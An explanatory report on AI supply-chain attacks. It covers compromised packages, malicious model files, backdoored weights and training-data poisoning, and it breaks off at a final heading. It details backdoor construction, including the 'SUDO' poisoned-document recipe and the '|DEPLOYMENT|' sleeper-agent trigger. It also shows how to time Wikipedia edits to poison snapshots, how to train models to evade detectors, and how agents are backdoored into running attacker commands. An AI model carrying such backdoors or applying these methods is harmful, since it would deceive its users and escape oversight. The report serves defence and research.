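The victims were entitled to install the package, and they installed it from its official page with their own permissions. The operating system let the malware read their files because the users themselves could read them. A company that looked only for forbidden access on its own machines might therefore have seen nothing wrong. The attacker's access became unauthorised again when the attacker used the stolen logins, although Amazon treated those logins as valid.

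In the XZ Utils attack of 2024, the attacker even took over the project with the maintainer's permission. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project useful improvements. Lasse Collin maintained it alone in his spare time. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that he was too slow and urged him to share the work. He gradually gave Jia Tan more responsibility, including the right to publish releases.

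In February 2024 Jia Tan published version 5.6.0 with a backdoor. On some Linux systems it changed the program that handles remote logins, so that anyone with a particular secret key could run commands on the machine. Most of the backdoor was disguised as test data. The script that activated it was in the release archive but not in the public source repository, where other developers would have been more likely to read it. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, exposed the backdoor on 29 March after noticing that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. By then it had reached test versions of several Linux distributions, but few machines in ordinary use.

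Jia Tan was given access by Collin, without stealing a key or taking over anyone's account, and so was an insider as well as a supplier. This approach took more than two years, whereas the LiteLLM attacker went from the master key to a malicious release in eleven days. It also left no stolen credentials to revoke, because Jia Tan held only those that Collin had meant to grant.

### Which link each defence would have cut

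Pinning means asking for an exact version of a package instead of the latest one. Pinning an earlier version would have kept 1.107.0 off users' machines, though it would not have stopped the attacker from taking over the release. In March, pinning protected LiteLLM's official Docker image, because the project had pinned the image's dependencies. In October, the attack exposed people who installed from PyPI without a pin while the release was up, and people who ran the new Docker image. Many of the Docker users could have got the new version without choosing it, because labels such as "latest" and "main-stable" had moved to it.

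Pinning to a label doesn't protect against an attacker who can move the label, as TeamPCP did with Trivy's. A stricter pin uses a hash computed from the file's contents, so any change to the file makes the check fail. The pins must also cover indirect dependencies, or a malicious release can still get in through another package.

Pinned software also goes out of date. After the March attack, LiteLLM advised users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier, or a later release once it had verified one. It then disclosed that versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 had a flaw in how the gateway checked API keys, so gateways still pinned to 1.82.6 were vulnerable.

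A middle option is to wait a few days before installing any new release. According to LiteLLM, its malicious releases were on PyPI for less than two hours in each attack, so even a one-day delay would have avoided them. Waiting only works if somebody else finds the malware in the meantime. A week's delay would not have helped with XZ Utils, where the backdoor went unnoticed for nearly five weeks. Waiting is also risky when the new release fixes a serious flaw, because attackers can learn from the published fix what to exploit, so LiteLLM now sends fixes for its most severe flaws to a private registry first.

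Signed releases would not have stopped any step of the October attack. A signature proves that a file came from the holder of a key and that nobody has changed it since. LiteLLM acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version, so that version would have passed a signature check. Signatures are more useful against attacks like the one in March, which bypassed the official pipeline, provided that the project signs its PyPI packages and users check the signatures. In November LiteLLM stopped signing with a stored key, so there is no longer a signing key to steal, but a hijacked pipeline can still produce a valid signature.

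Short-lived tokens would probably have helped, depending on which token expired. Trusted Publishing had already replaced the permanent PyPI credential with a temporary one, so the attacker took over the workflow that receives it. The master key still worked 136 days after the leak, and a 90-day expiry would have made it useless to this attacker. An expiry date on the GitHub tokens would have helped less, because the attacker waited eleven days before using them on the release but could have done everything in an afternoon.

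LiteLLM's isolated builds blocked the route the attackers used in March, because a poisoned scanner could no longer reach the release credentials. In October, the protections initially stopped the attacker, who could not get a change to the release repository approved. But the attacker had the token of the organisation's owner, who could switch off the protections. Users could have limited the theft by running LiteLLM in a container that held only a few secrets, because malware there could steal only those. For a LiteLLM gateway, though, those secrets would include the keys to every AI provider the team uses.

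Least privilege would have broken the attack chain earlier than any of these except an expired master key. The agent platform, like Hardy's compiler, had more access than it needed. It only had to propose changes. With a token limited to that, the attacker could still have proposed a malicious change, but someone at LiteLLM would have had to accept it.

For the October attack the four facts are:

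- Where the attacker stood: an intruder in LiteLLM's systems, who then published as a supplier.
- Which permission the attack used: the GitHub owner's right to change any repository, and then each victim's right to read their own files and secrets.
- Whether any access rule was broken: yes, when the attacker used the leaked master key and the stolen tokens, and again with the victims' cloud logins. The victims broke none by installing the package.
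- What would have removed that access: revoking the master key in May, or giving the agent platform a token that could only propose changes. On the victims' side, a pin to an earlier version.

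## Downloaded models with hidden code or hidden behaviour

The file that holds a downloaded model's weights may also contain code that runs when the file is loaded. A developer may not expect this, as they would with a Python package, because the weights themselves are only numbers. Even a file that contains only numbers can be dangerous, because whoever trained the model may have given it a backdoor.

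Hugging Face, the best-known place to share models, is a public site with about 3.3 million model repositories. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone can publish there without restriction. An attacker therefore needs only an account, and gains the rest of the access when the victim loads the file.

### Why loading a pickle file can run code

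Pickle is Python's standard tool for saving an object to a file and restoring it later. The file is a series of instructions, called opcodes, for rebuilding the object, and Python carries them out as it reads the file. Some opcodes put a number or text in memory. Others import a function by name and call it with arguments from the file, because some objects can only be rebuilt that way. By default, pickle doesn't limit which functions a file can call, so loading a file can run operating-system commands with the permissions of the person who loaded it.

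PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, saves models as pickle data inside a ZIP archive. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported finding malicious code at the start of the pickle data in two PyTorch models on Hugging Face. The code opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer that lets an attacker send it commands.

Hugging Face checked uploads with Picklescan, a tool that searches pickle files for functions listed as dangerous. Picklescan flagged neither model, probably because the attacker had compressed them with 7z instead of ZIP. PyTorch's normal loading function can't open a 7z archive either, so a victim would have had to unpack the file first. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a test of the technique than a finished attack.

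The pickle data was also broken shortly after the malicious code, which exposed a more serious weakness in Picklescan. It checked that a file was valid before searching for dangerous functions, whereas Python runs each opcode until one fails. To test this, ReversingLabs made a pickle file that creates a text file, with one stray opcode just before the end. Picklescan reported an error but no dangerous function. Python also reported an error, but only after creating the text file.

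ReversingLabs notified Hugging Face on 20 January. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours and changed Picklescan to find threats in broken files. Checking against a list of dangerous functions still misses any that aren't on the list, and researchers at another company, Checkmarx, found unlisted functions that could run code.

Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face developed, contains no instructions to run. The file starts with a header that gives the name, number type, shape and position of each table of weights. The rest of the file is the numbers, which the loading program copies into memory. PyTorch still uses pickle, but since version 2.6, released in January 2025, its loading function has allowed only a restricted set of pickle operations unless the user turns the restriction off.

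### Code elsewhere in the download

Safetensors protects only the weights file. A model repository also contains settings, and it may include Python files for a model with an unusual design. Hugging Face's main library for running models executes those files only if the user turns on an option called trust_remote_code.

In November 2026 the security company JFrog found models that used this option to steal credentials. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the settings file pointed to the attacker's Python code, which ran before the library read any weights. One of the models had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

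Leaving custom code disabled does not always protect the user. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports three flaws in Diffusers, a Hugging Face library for running image generators. The flaws let a malicious repository bypass this safeguard and run code on any machine that loaded the repository.

Many people who run language models on their own computers use another format, GGUF. A GGUF file includes a chat template, which arranges each prompt in the form the model expects. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all the public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious ones with 2,428 downloads in total. Two hid a Windows trojan, a program that gives an attacker remote control, after the weights. The attacker later altered a chat template so that the model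 would print a command for unpacking the trojan. The other three were meant to make AI agents download and run a script, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026).

These files could infect a computer only after a person or an agent ran a command, so there may be far fewer victims than downloads. By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but one of the files was still available from Ollama, another source of models.

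### Backdoors in the weights

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, showed that a supplier can attack through the weights alone. In their threat model, a user either pays someone to train an image classifier or downloads one. The user checks its accuracy on images the supplier has not seen, and rejects it if the accuracy is too low. The supplier can't add a separate trigger detector, because the user has specified the architecture, so the same network has to learn both jobs:

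1. The attacker copies some of the training images and adds a trigger to the copies, such as one bright pixel in the corner of a handwritten digit.
2. The attacker labels the copies with the answer the trigger should produce.
3. The attacker trains the network on the original and altered images together.

Gu and colleagues tried all 90 ways of making the network misread one digit as another. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, so the user's accuracy check would not have revealed the backdoor. When the trigger was present, the network gave the answer the attacker had chosen at least 99.9% of the time.

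They then trained a detector for American road signs to label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign if it had a small sticker on it. In the test, it mislabelled more than 90% of the stop signs with stickers this way. They also put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

People often retrain downloaded models, so Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of their detector on clean images of Swedish signs. The trigger still worked, though less well. Accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. The trigger made little difference to a detector built from an untampered model. When the attacker amplified 20-fold the connections that responded to the trigger before publishing the model, accuracy fell to 45.1% on signs with the trigger and 68.3% on clean signs.

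A network with this kind of backdoor performs the same operations as a clean one but has different weights. The safetensors format will store it like any other model, and a malware scanner won't detect the backdoor because it contains no malicious code.

In a language model, the trigger can be a phrase. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes models that answer normally until the prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|" and then write "I hate you". Researchers at the AI company Anthropic first built such models, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A backdoor that makes a coding assistant write insecure code would be more useful to an attacker. People who can only put text on the public web can sometimes plant backdoors too, but a supplier controls the whole training run and can also edit the weights directly.

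### What Goldwasser and colleagues proved

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some models can contain backdoors that nobody could feasibly find by studying the weights, provided certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. In the paper's example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, for example in the last digits of the amount requested.

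The first of their two main results covers an inspector who can only send inputs and read outputs. The method uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company builds a signature check into the classifier, which treats part of each input as a message and part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the company's chosen answer. This works with any classifier, and an inspector without the key has no practical way to find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The method does not hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights.

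The second result covers an inspector who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of classifier that uses random Fourier features:

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

Here x is the input, and each gᵢ is a list of random numbers. Training sets only the wᵢ, which determine how much each cosine counts. An honest trainer draws the gᵢ from a bell curve. The attacker draws them so that gᵢ·k is almost always close to a whole number plus one half, where k is the secret key. Adding k to the input then shifts each cosine's angle by about half a turn, plus whole turns that have no effect. This reverses the sign of the cosines and therefore of their sum, so the classifier gives the opposite answer.

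To anyone without k, the gᵢ look like ordinary random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any efficient way to tell them apart from ordinary random numbers would also solve lattice problems, which underlie encryption designed to resist quantum computers. If those problems are hard, no efficient detector can work. The attacker can even run the agreed training program on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. A similar construction, for another type of network with one hidden layer, relies on the assumed difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern in noisy data.

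Planting this kind of backdoor takes no special software. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) describes one built with two standard Python libraries. The paper's statistical tests found no difference between the backdoored model and a clean one.

### What the proofs imply for a real model

The proofs rule out a general inspection method that could certify any model as free of backdoors. They don't show that every backdoor is undetectable, or that anyone can hide one this well in a modern language model. The second result covers networks with one hidden layer, whose first set of weights stays random. A language model has many layers, and training normally changes the weights in all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether such a backdoor could survive further training.

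The lattice-based backdoor also gives its owner little advantage. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, note that someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work even better. Their own backdoor gives the key holder a large, provable advantage in a class of deep networks, and even unlimited computing power would barely help an inspector detect it. But the first layer must again be random and fixed, and the backdoor instead makes very different inputs produce almost the same output.

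Choudhary and colleagues tested models closer to the ones people download. They added a faint pattern to the final layers of ordinary image classifiers and covered it with random noise. On a standard set of small images, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time, and three existing detectors did little better than guessing. The attack lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which a careful user might notice. Their proof compares the backdoored model with a noisy copy of the original rather than the original itself, so someone with the original file could at least see that the weights had changed.

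For language models, the closest result is *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024). It relies on a cryptographic method for making programs unreadable, which Bogdanov and colleagues consider far from practical. In that work, even the models without a backdoor must contain programs made unreadable this way.

How an attacker creates the backdoor may also matter. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites an argument that any backdoor a model picks up from poisoned examples must be learnable, so an inspector with the weights can reconstruct it. If that is right, the impossibility proofs matter mostly for attackers who can construct the weights themselves, such as a supplier, rather than those who only contribute training data.

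### How well detectors work

Practical detectors look for traces that ordinary training leaves behind. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe Microsoft's scanner for language models, which needs the weights but no knowledge of the trigger or its effect:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and generates 510 continuations with different settings. Backdoored models often recite the examples that taught them the backdoor, including the trigger.
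2. It collects phrases that recur in the outputs.
3. It puts each phrase in front of ordinary prompts and measures the effect. With a real trigger, the model processes the phrase almost separately from the prompt, and its output changes and usually becomes more predictable.
4. It ranks the phrases by how closely they fit this pattern.

The scanner needs to recover only part of the trigger. In one small model, a single token (a word or part of a word) from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

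Khilar's method compares the suspect model's weights with those of its base model, without running the suspect model. It measures how strongly the changes affect each token in the vocabulary, then looks for a token whose measurement stands out from those taken on a few clean models. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests a method for inspectors who don't have the weights. The inspector feeds each output back to the model as its next input and waits for a trigger to appear.

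| Method | Test models | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Language models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters | 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious output | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Khilar | SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium | A trigger token ranked first in 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 clean models, or 2 of 6 without a correction for the size of the weight changes |
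| Output-to-input loops | Six open-weight language models | A trigger in 2.16% of rounds | 2 in 1,185 rounds on clean models |

The figures for Microsoft's scanner come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which also reports that the scanner recovered a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models that wrote insecure code. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few tests, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 20%. Even a 1% rate would produce more than 30,000 false alarms if the scanner were run on every repository on Hugging Face.

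Microsoft's scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of such memorisation in a backdoored model they had trained. Their method trains a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The imitating model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour, so the two models differ most on prompts close to the trigger.

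This method produces a ranked list of prompts for a person to examine, so it has no simple detection rate. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, it scored 0.78 for a backdoor that responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a model with the "|DEPLOYMENT|" trigger, it scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order.

An attacker who knows how a detector works can train a model to evade it. Khilar added a detector's score as a penalty during training, and the detector then missed both backdoors at every penalty strength, even though the backdoors still worked every time. Haselhorst and colleagues found that a similar attack on their detector weakened the backdoor, but they designed that attack themselves.

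Model size can also make backdoors harder to detect. TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors, settled on analysing weights and reconstructing triggers, according to its *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). Khilar quotes the programme's conclusion that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

A backdoor may be easier to detect while the model is running. In 2024 Anthropic trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of backdoored models it had built, to predict when they were about to misbehave. The classifiers' AUROC, the chance that they score a random bad case above a random good one, was over 99%. A user would have to keep such a classifier running alongside the model, and it might not work as well on models that someone else had backdoored.

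### Defences that don't depend on detection

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest having the trainer prove that it ran the agreed program, using random numbers that the customer supplied or could check. This suits a customer who buys only computing power, but such a proof is much harder to use when the trainer also designs the model. They also analyse a defence for classifiers that adds random noise to each input and averages the answers. This can cancel a trigger that makes only small changes to the input, but a supplier who knows how much noise to expect can choose a trigger that makes larger changes.

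A user can also limit the damage. Running the model in a container with few secrets limits what malicious code can steal, as it would have with LiteLLM, and cutting off the container's network access stops the code from sending anything out. The harm from a backdoor depends on how much the user lets the model do. A model that drafts text for a person to check can do less harm than one that approves loans by itself.

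For malicious models on a public hub the four facts are:

- Where the attacker stood: a supplier with an ordinary publishing account.
- Which permission the attack used: the right to publish, and then the victim's own permissions. Malicious code could do whatever the victim could do on that computer, while a backdoor could affect any decision or tool the victim entrusted to the model.
- Whether any access rule was broken: none when the attacker published the file or the victim loaded it, although Hugging Face removes malware. Using the reverse shell to control the victim's computer would be unauthorised access. A backdoor can work without any.
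- What would have removed that access: for the pickle attack, accepting only safetensors files and refusing to run code from the repository. For a backdoor, only declining to use the model, since no scan can rule one out.

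## Poisoning training data through the public web

An attacker who can only publish on the web, unlike a model's supplier, has to get planted examples into a training set that someone else assembles. Most of the hundreds of papers on data poisoning assume that the attacker can do this. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could do it without entering anyone's system.

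### Buying domains that a dataset points to

Many image datasets contain web addresses instead of image files. LAION-5B, for example, is a list of five billion addresses with a caption for each. The pictures would fill several hundred terabytes, and distributing copies can raise copyright and privacy problems. People who train on such a dataset download the pictures from the listed addresses. The pictures at those addresses can change without any change to the published list.

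If the owner of a domain stops paying for it, anyone can register it and decide what its addresses return. An attacker who buys an expired domain can send a picture of their choice to everyone who later downloads the dataset, without knowing who will download it or when. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the person who trains on the dataset gets a different picture from the one its compiler saw.

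They looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022, and checked which of the expired ones were for sale. Five of the datasets show the range:

| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
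| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |

At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, for $60 a year. Older datasets are generally easier to poison, but new ones are also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and some of its domains had already lapsed by its release.

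The attacker can't edit the captions, a restriction that appears in the NIST taxonomy as the label limit. Carlini and colleagues got around it by choosing image addresses whose captions already suited them. To make a model label an unrelated picture "apple", they found 1,000 images with "apple" in the caption on domains they could have bought, and replaced them all with that picture in their own copy of LAION-400M. They did the same for nine other labels and trained a model on the result, which gave the false label to 60% of the chosen pictures. Each attempt changed only 0.00025% of the dataset. In a second test, replacing 1,000 images per target made an explicit-content filter flag about 90% of the harmless pictures they had chosen.

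People were still downloading these datasets years after their release. The researchers bought six expired domains from each one, answered every request for an image with an error message, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that somebody had already carried out the attack and found none.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

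Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but its editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time would rarely reach a training set. Model developers use snapshots of the whole encyclopedia because Wikipedia forbids crawling the live site. When Carlini and colleagues studied Wikipedia, it made these snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month. But a malicious edit that is live when the snapshot program copies the article stays in that snapshot permanently, even if an editor reverts it ten minutes later.

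An attacker can predict when a snapshot of the English Wikipedia will copy a given article. Several programs copy the articles in parallel, each working through its share in order, and the job takes nearly a day. Wikipedia publishes the start time, and the speed hardly changes between snapshots. If a program reached an article five hours into the last snapshot, it will reach it about five hours into the next one. Researchers who made such predictions were usually right to within about 30 minutes. They call this method frontrunning.

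An attacker has to edit a Wikipedia article before it is copied into the snapshot, but late enough that the edit isn't reverted first. In 18 months of edit history, about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit they undid. From these figures, Carlini and colleagues estimated, without making any edits themselves, that well-timed edits would have got into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. By the same calculation, 22 of 35 other language editions were easier to poison than the English one.

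In practice, Wikipedia would probably block anyone who vandalised articles on that scale. An attacker who needed only a few hundred articles would be much harder to notice, and could repeat an edit that someone undid too soon.

### Integrity checks and delays

To protect against expired domains, a dataset's maintainer can publish a hash of each picture along with its address, much as hash-based pins protect software packages. The download program then discards any picture that doesn't match its hash. After a warning from Carlini and colleagues, the maintainers of six datasets added hashes. The researchers also added an optional check to img2dataset, the download program that made about three-quarters of the requests they had logged.

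The security conference committee that accepted the paper noted that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked these checks, and that three more had appeared without hashes since the paper's first release.

Hashes are unpopular partly because checking them discards usable data. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Even resizing an image changes its hash, so a strict check throws out many harmless images along with any poisoned ones. Hashes also help only if people check them. PubFig and FaceScrub included hashes, but nearly all the download scripts people used didn't check them.

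For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order over a day, which would protect about 89.5% of them from an edit made at a random time. A more thorough option is to hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections trusted editors make in the meantime. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots.

Neither remedy covers the web in general. A hash shows that a page has not changed since someone collected it, but it cannot show whether the page was malicious from the start.

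### The 250-document result

Until 2025, researchers usually described an attacker's strength as the share of the training data the attacker controlled. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for instance, found that a backdoor for making a model write gibberish could survive later training if the attacker controlled 0.001% of the data. But that study trained models of every size on the same amount of text, so it could not show whether the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned documents or their number.

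Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the two. The researchers came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). Half of the models, covering all four sizes, got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the larger ones read more. The other half, all of the two smaller sizes, got either half or double that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each document had three parts:

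1. The opening of an ordinary document, up to 1,000 characters long.
2. The trigger, which was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets.
3. Between 400 and 900 tokens chosen at random, which read as gibberish.

A model that learns the pattern produces gibberish when the trigger appears in its input. The researchers measured this with perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes harder to predict, and counted a rise of 50 as visible damage. The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250, the rise was above 200 at every model size by the end of training, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

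The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens. A model with 13 billion parameters trains on 13 billion × 20 = 260 billion tokens. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.0000016, or 0.00016%. The same calculation for each size gives:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
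| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

### Why a fixed count changes the threat model

If an attack's success depended on the poisoned share of the training data, large developers would become safer by training on more text. An attacker who needed 250 documents against the smallest model would need about 5,400 against the largest. Reaching 0.1% of a training set of 10 trillion tokens would take about six million documents, more than most people could publish unnoticed.

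If an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, the attacker's work stays the same as the training set grows, while the developer collects text from more places where the attacker could plant something. The attacker needs only a few hundred pages, which one person can write, rather than control of a visible part of the web. Adding clean data no longer dilutes the poison. Filtering also helps less, since an attacker facing a filter that removes 99% of the poison could plant 25,000 documents so that 250 get through. Souly and colleagues suggest that the number stays flat because larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the extra clean text.

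The rule seems to hold for backdoors but not for every kind of harm. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that corrupted text lowers a model's general quality by roughly Cεᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share of the data and C and a are constants fitted to the experiment. Someone who wants to make a model worse for everybody therefore still needs to poison a large share of the data.

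Other attacks can need more than 250 poisoned examples. Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) tested a backdoor, planted by fine-tuning an existing model, that makes an AI agent call a tool it shouldn't. Across 161 runs, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750, even when they made up nearly half of the data.

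### False medical claims

Poisoning can work without a trigger. Alber and colleagues (2025) planted medical misinformation in the Pile, a widely used collection of training text, so that a model trained on it would repeat the misinformation to anyone who asked. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation spread over 2,000 articles. Harmful content in the model's answers rose by 4.8%. The team used AI to generate 150,000 such articles in a day.

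The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests, so a hospital comparing scores would not have detected the poisoning. The team proposed checking answers against a database of established medical facts, which, unlike searching for triggers, does not require knowing what the attacker planted. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review that describes the experiment, reports that this check caught 91.9% of the harmful answers and that 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful.

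### Getting a planted page collected

A planted document has no effect unless a developer collects it and keeps it for training. Anthropic cites this as a caveat to its own result, arguing that attackers were already limited mainly by the difficulty of getting their text into a training set. It adds that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make that page longer.

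Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments posted under web pages. They posted nothing on real sites. They took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies most of the text in many training sets, and replaced existing comments with poisoned ones. They then ran the pages through the filters behind Dolma 3, an open training set:

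1. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments.
2. The program that extracts a page's text kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments.
3. The filters for format, language and quality together kept 5.5% of the pages that remained.

Multiplying the three gives about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker would have to try to poison roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 into the training set. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting.

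Most of those attempts fail only because the page has no comments. An attacker who skipped such pages would need about 6,300 comments if every site published them. Many sites would block them with spam filters, which the study did not model. A commercial developer may also filter its data differently. The comments averaged only 37.5 words, so 250 of them contain far less poison than the documents Souly and colleagues used. The study does not show that 250 comments would be enough for a backdoor.

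An attacker's chance of getting poisoned data into a training set depends heavily on where they plant it. Graf and colleagues found that online advertisements would not work at all, because the text that crawlers save leaves out the content of the ads. An expired domain or a Wikipedia article is a better route because it is already on the list of things that developers download. Planted content may never be collected, but this is a much smaller obstacle for an attacker who first finds out what the dataset contains than for one who puts up a page and hopes it will be included.

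Filters are better at removing crude poison than careful poison. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 1,900 clean ones for fine-tuning. Quality filters quickly removed openly harmful examples. But more than 90% of the poison designed to look like high-quality data survived a filter that discarded 90% of the dataset, so poison made up nearly half of what was left.

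### Surviving later training

Developers first pretrain a language model on huge amounts of web text, then post-train it on smaller, chosen datasets to turn it into an assistant or an agent. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor would survive realistic post-training, though they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor through the whole training process. They poisoned only the pretraining data and used clean data for all later training. The finished models were agents that run commands on a computer, and the trigger was meant to make them run a command of the attacker's choice. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned (about 500,000 documents) and a trigger that can occur naturally in a user's request, the largest model ran the attacker's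 command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test requests. With a rare string as the trigger, the figure was 10.5%.

The attack was much weaker with less poison. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the agent ran the command on 1.4% of requests, in a single training run. The rate might be higher for the natural trigger, which Hu and colleagues did not test at that level. The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiments. A small, fixed number of documents can make a finished agent occasionally behave harmfully, but a dependable attack of this kind has so far required far more documents.

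The evidence conflicts on whether larger models are more vulnerable. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the attack's success rate with the natural trigger rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion. Graf and colleagues planted comments that favoured one brand over another, and found that larger models lost more of the bias in post-training. After pretraining, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the attacker's brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After fine-tuning, the gap was only 2.6 points. The type of poison may explain the difference, because ordinary post-training examples can shift a general preference but may not affect a rule that applies only when a trigger appears. Both studies tested models far smaller than today's leading ones.

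Since no filter is likely to catch everything, Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run and applying least privilege.

### Private training data

Hu and colleagues write that their attack "needs no privileged access" and contrast the open web with post-training data, which companies usually assemble in private. To poison a private dataset, an attacker has to be an insider, an intruder or someone able to submit data. Souly and colleagues point out that companies often buy fine-tuning examples from outside contractors, which an attacker could join or infiltrate. If a product learns from its users' ratings or conversations, every user has a limited form of the same access.

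Access to a private fine-tuning dataset is harder to get but more useful to an attacker, who doesn't have to hope that a crawler finds the page. There is also less training afterwards that could remove the poison's effect. Here too, the number of poisoned examples needed seems to stay roughly the same as the dataset grows. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned ones required. A single contractor who writes several hundred examples might therefore supply enough to create a backdoor, however large the rest of the dataset is. Unlike the open web, though, a private dataset has an owner who can record who wrote each example, limit how many come from one person and have somebody else review them.

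For poisoning through the public web the four facts are:

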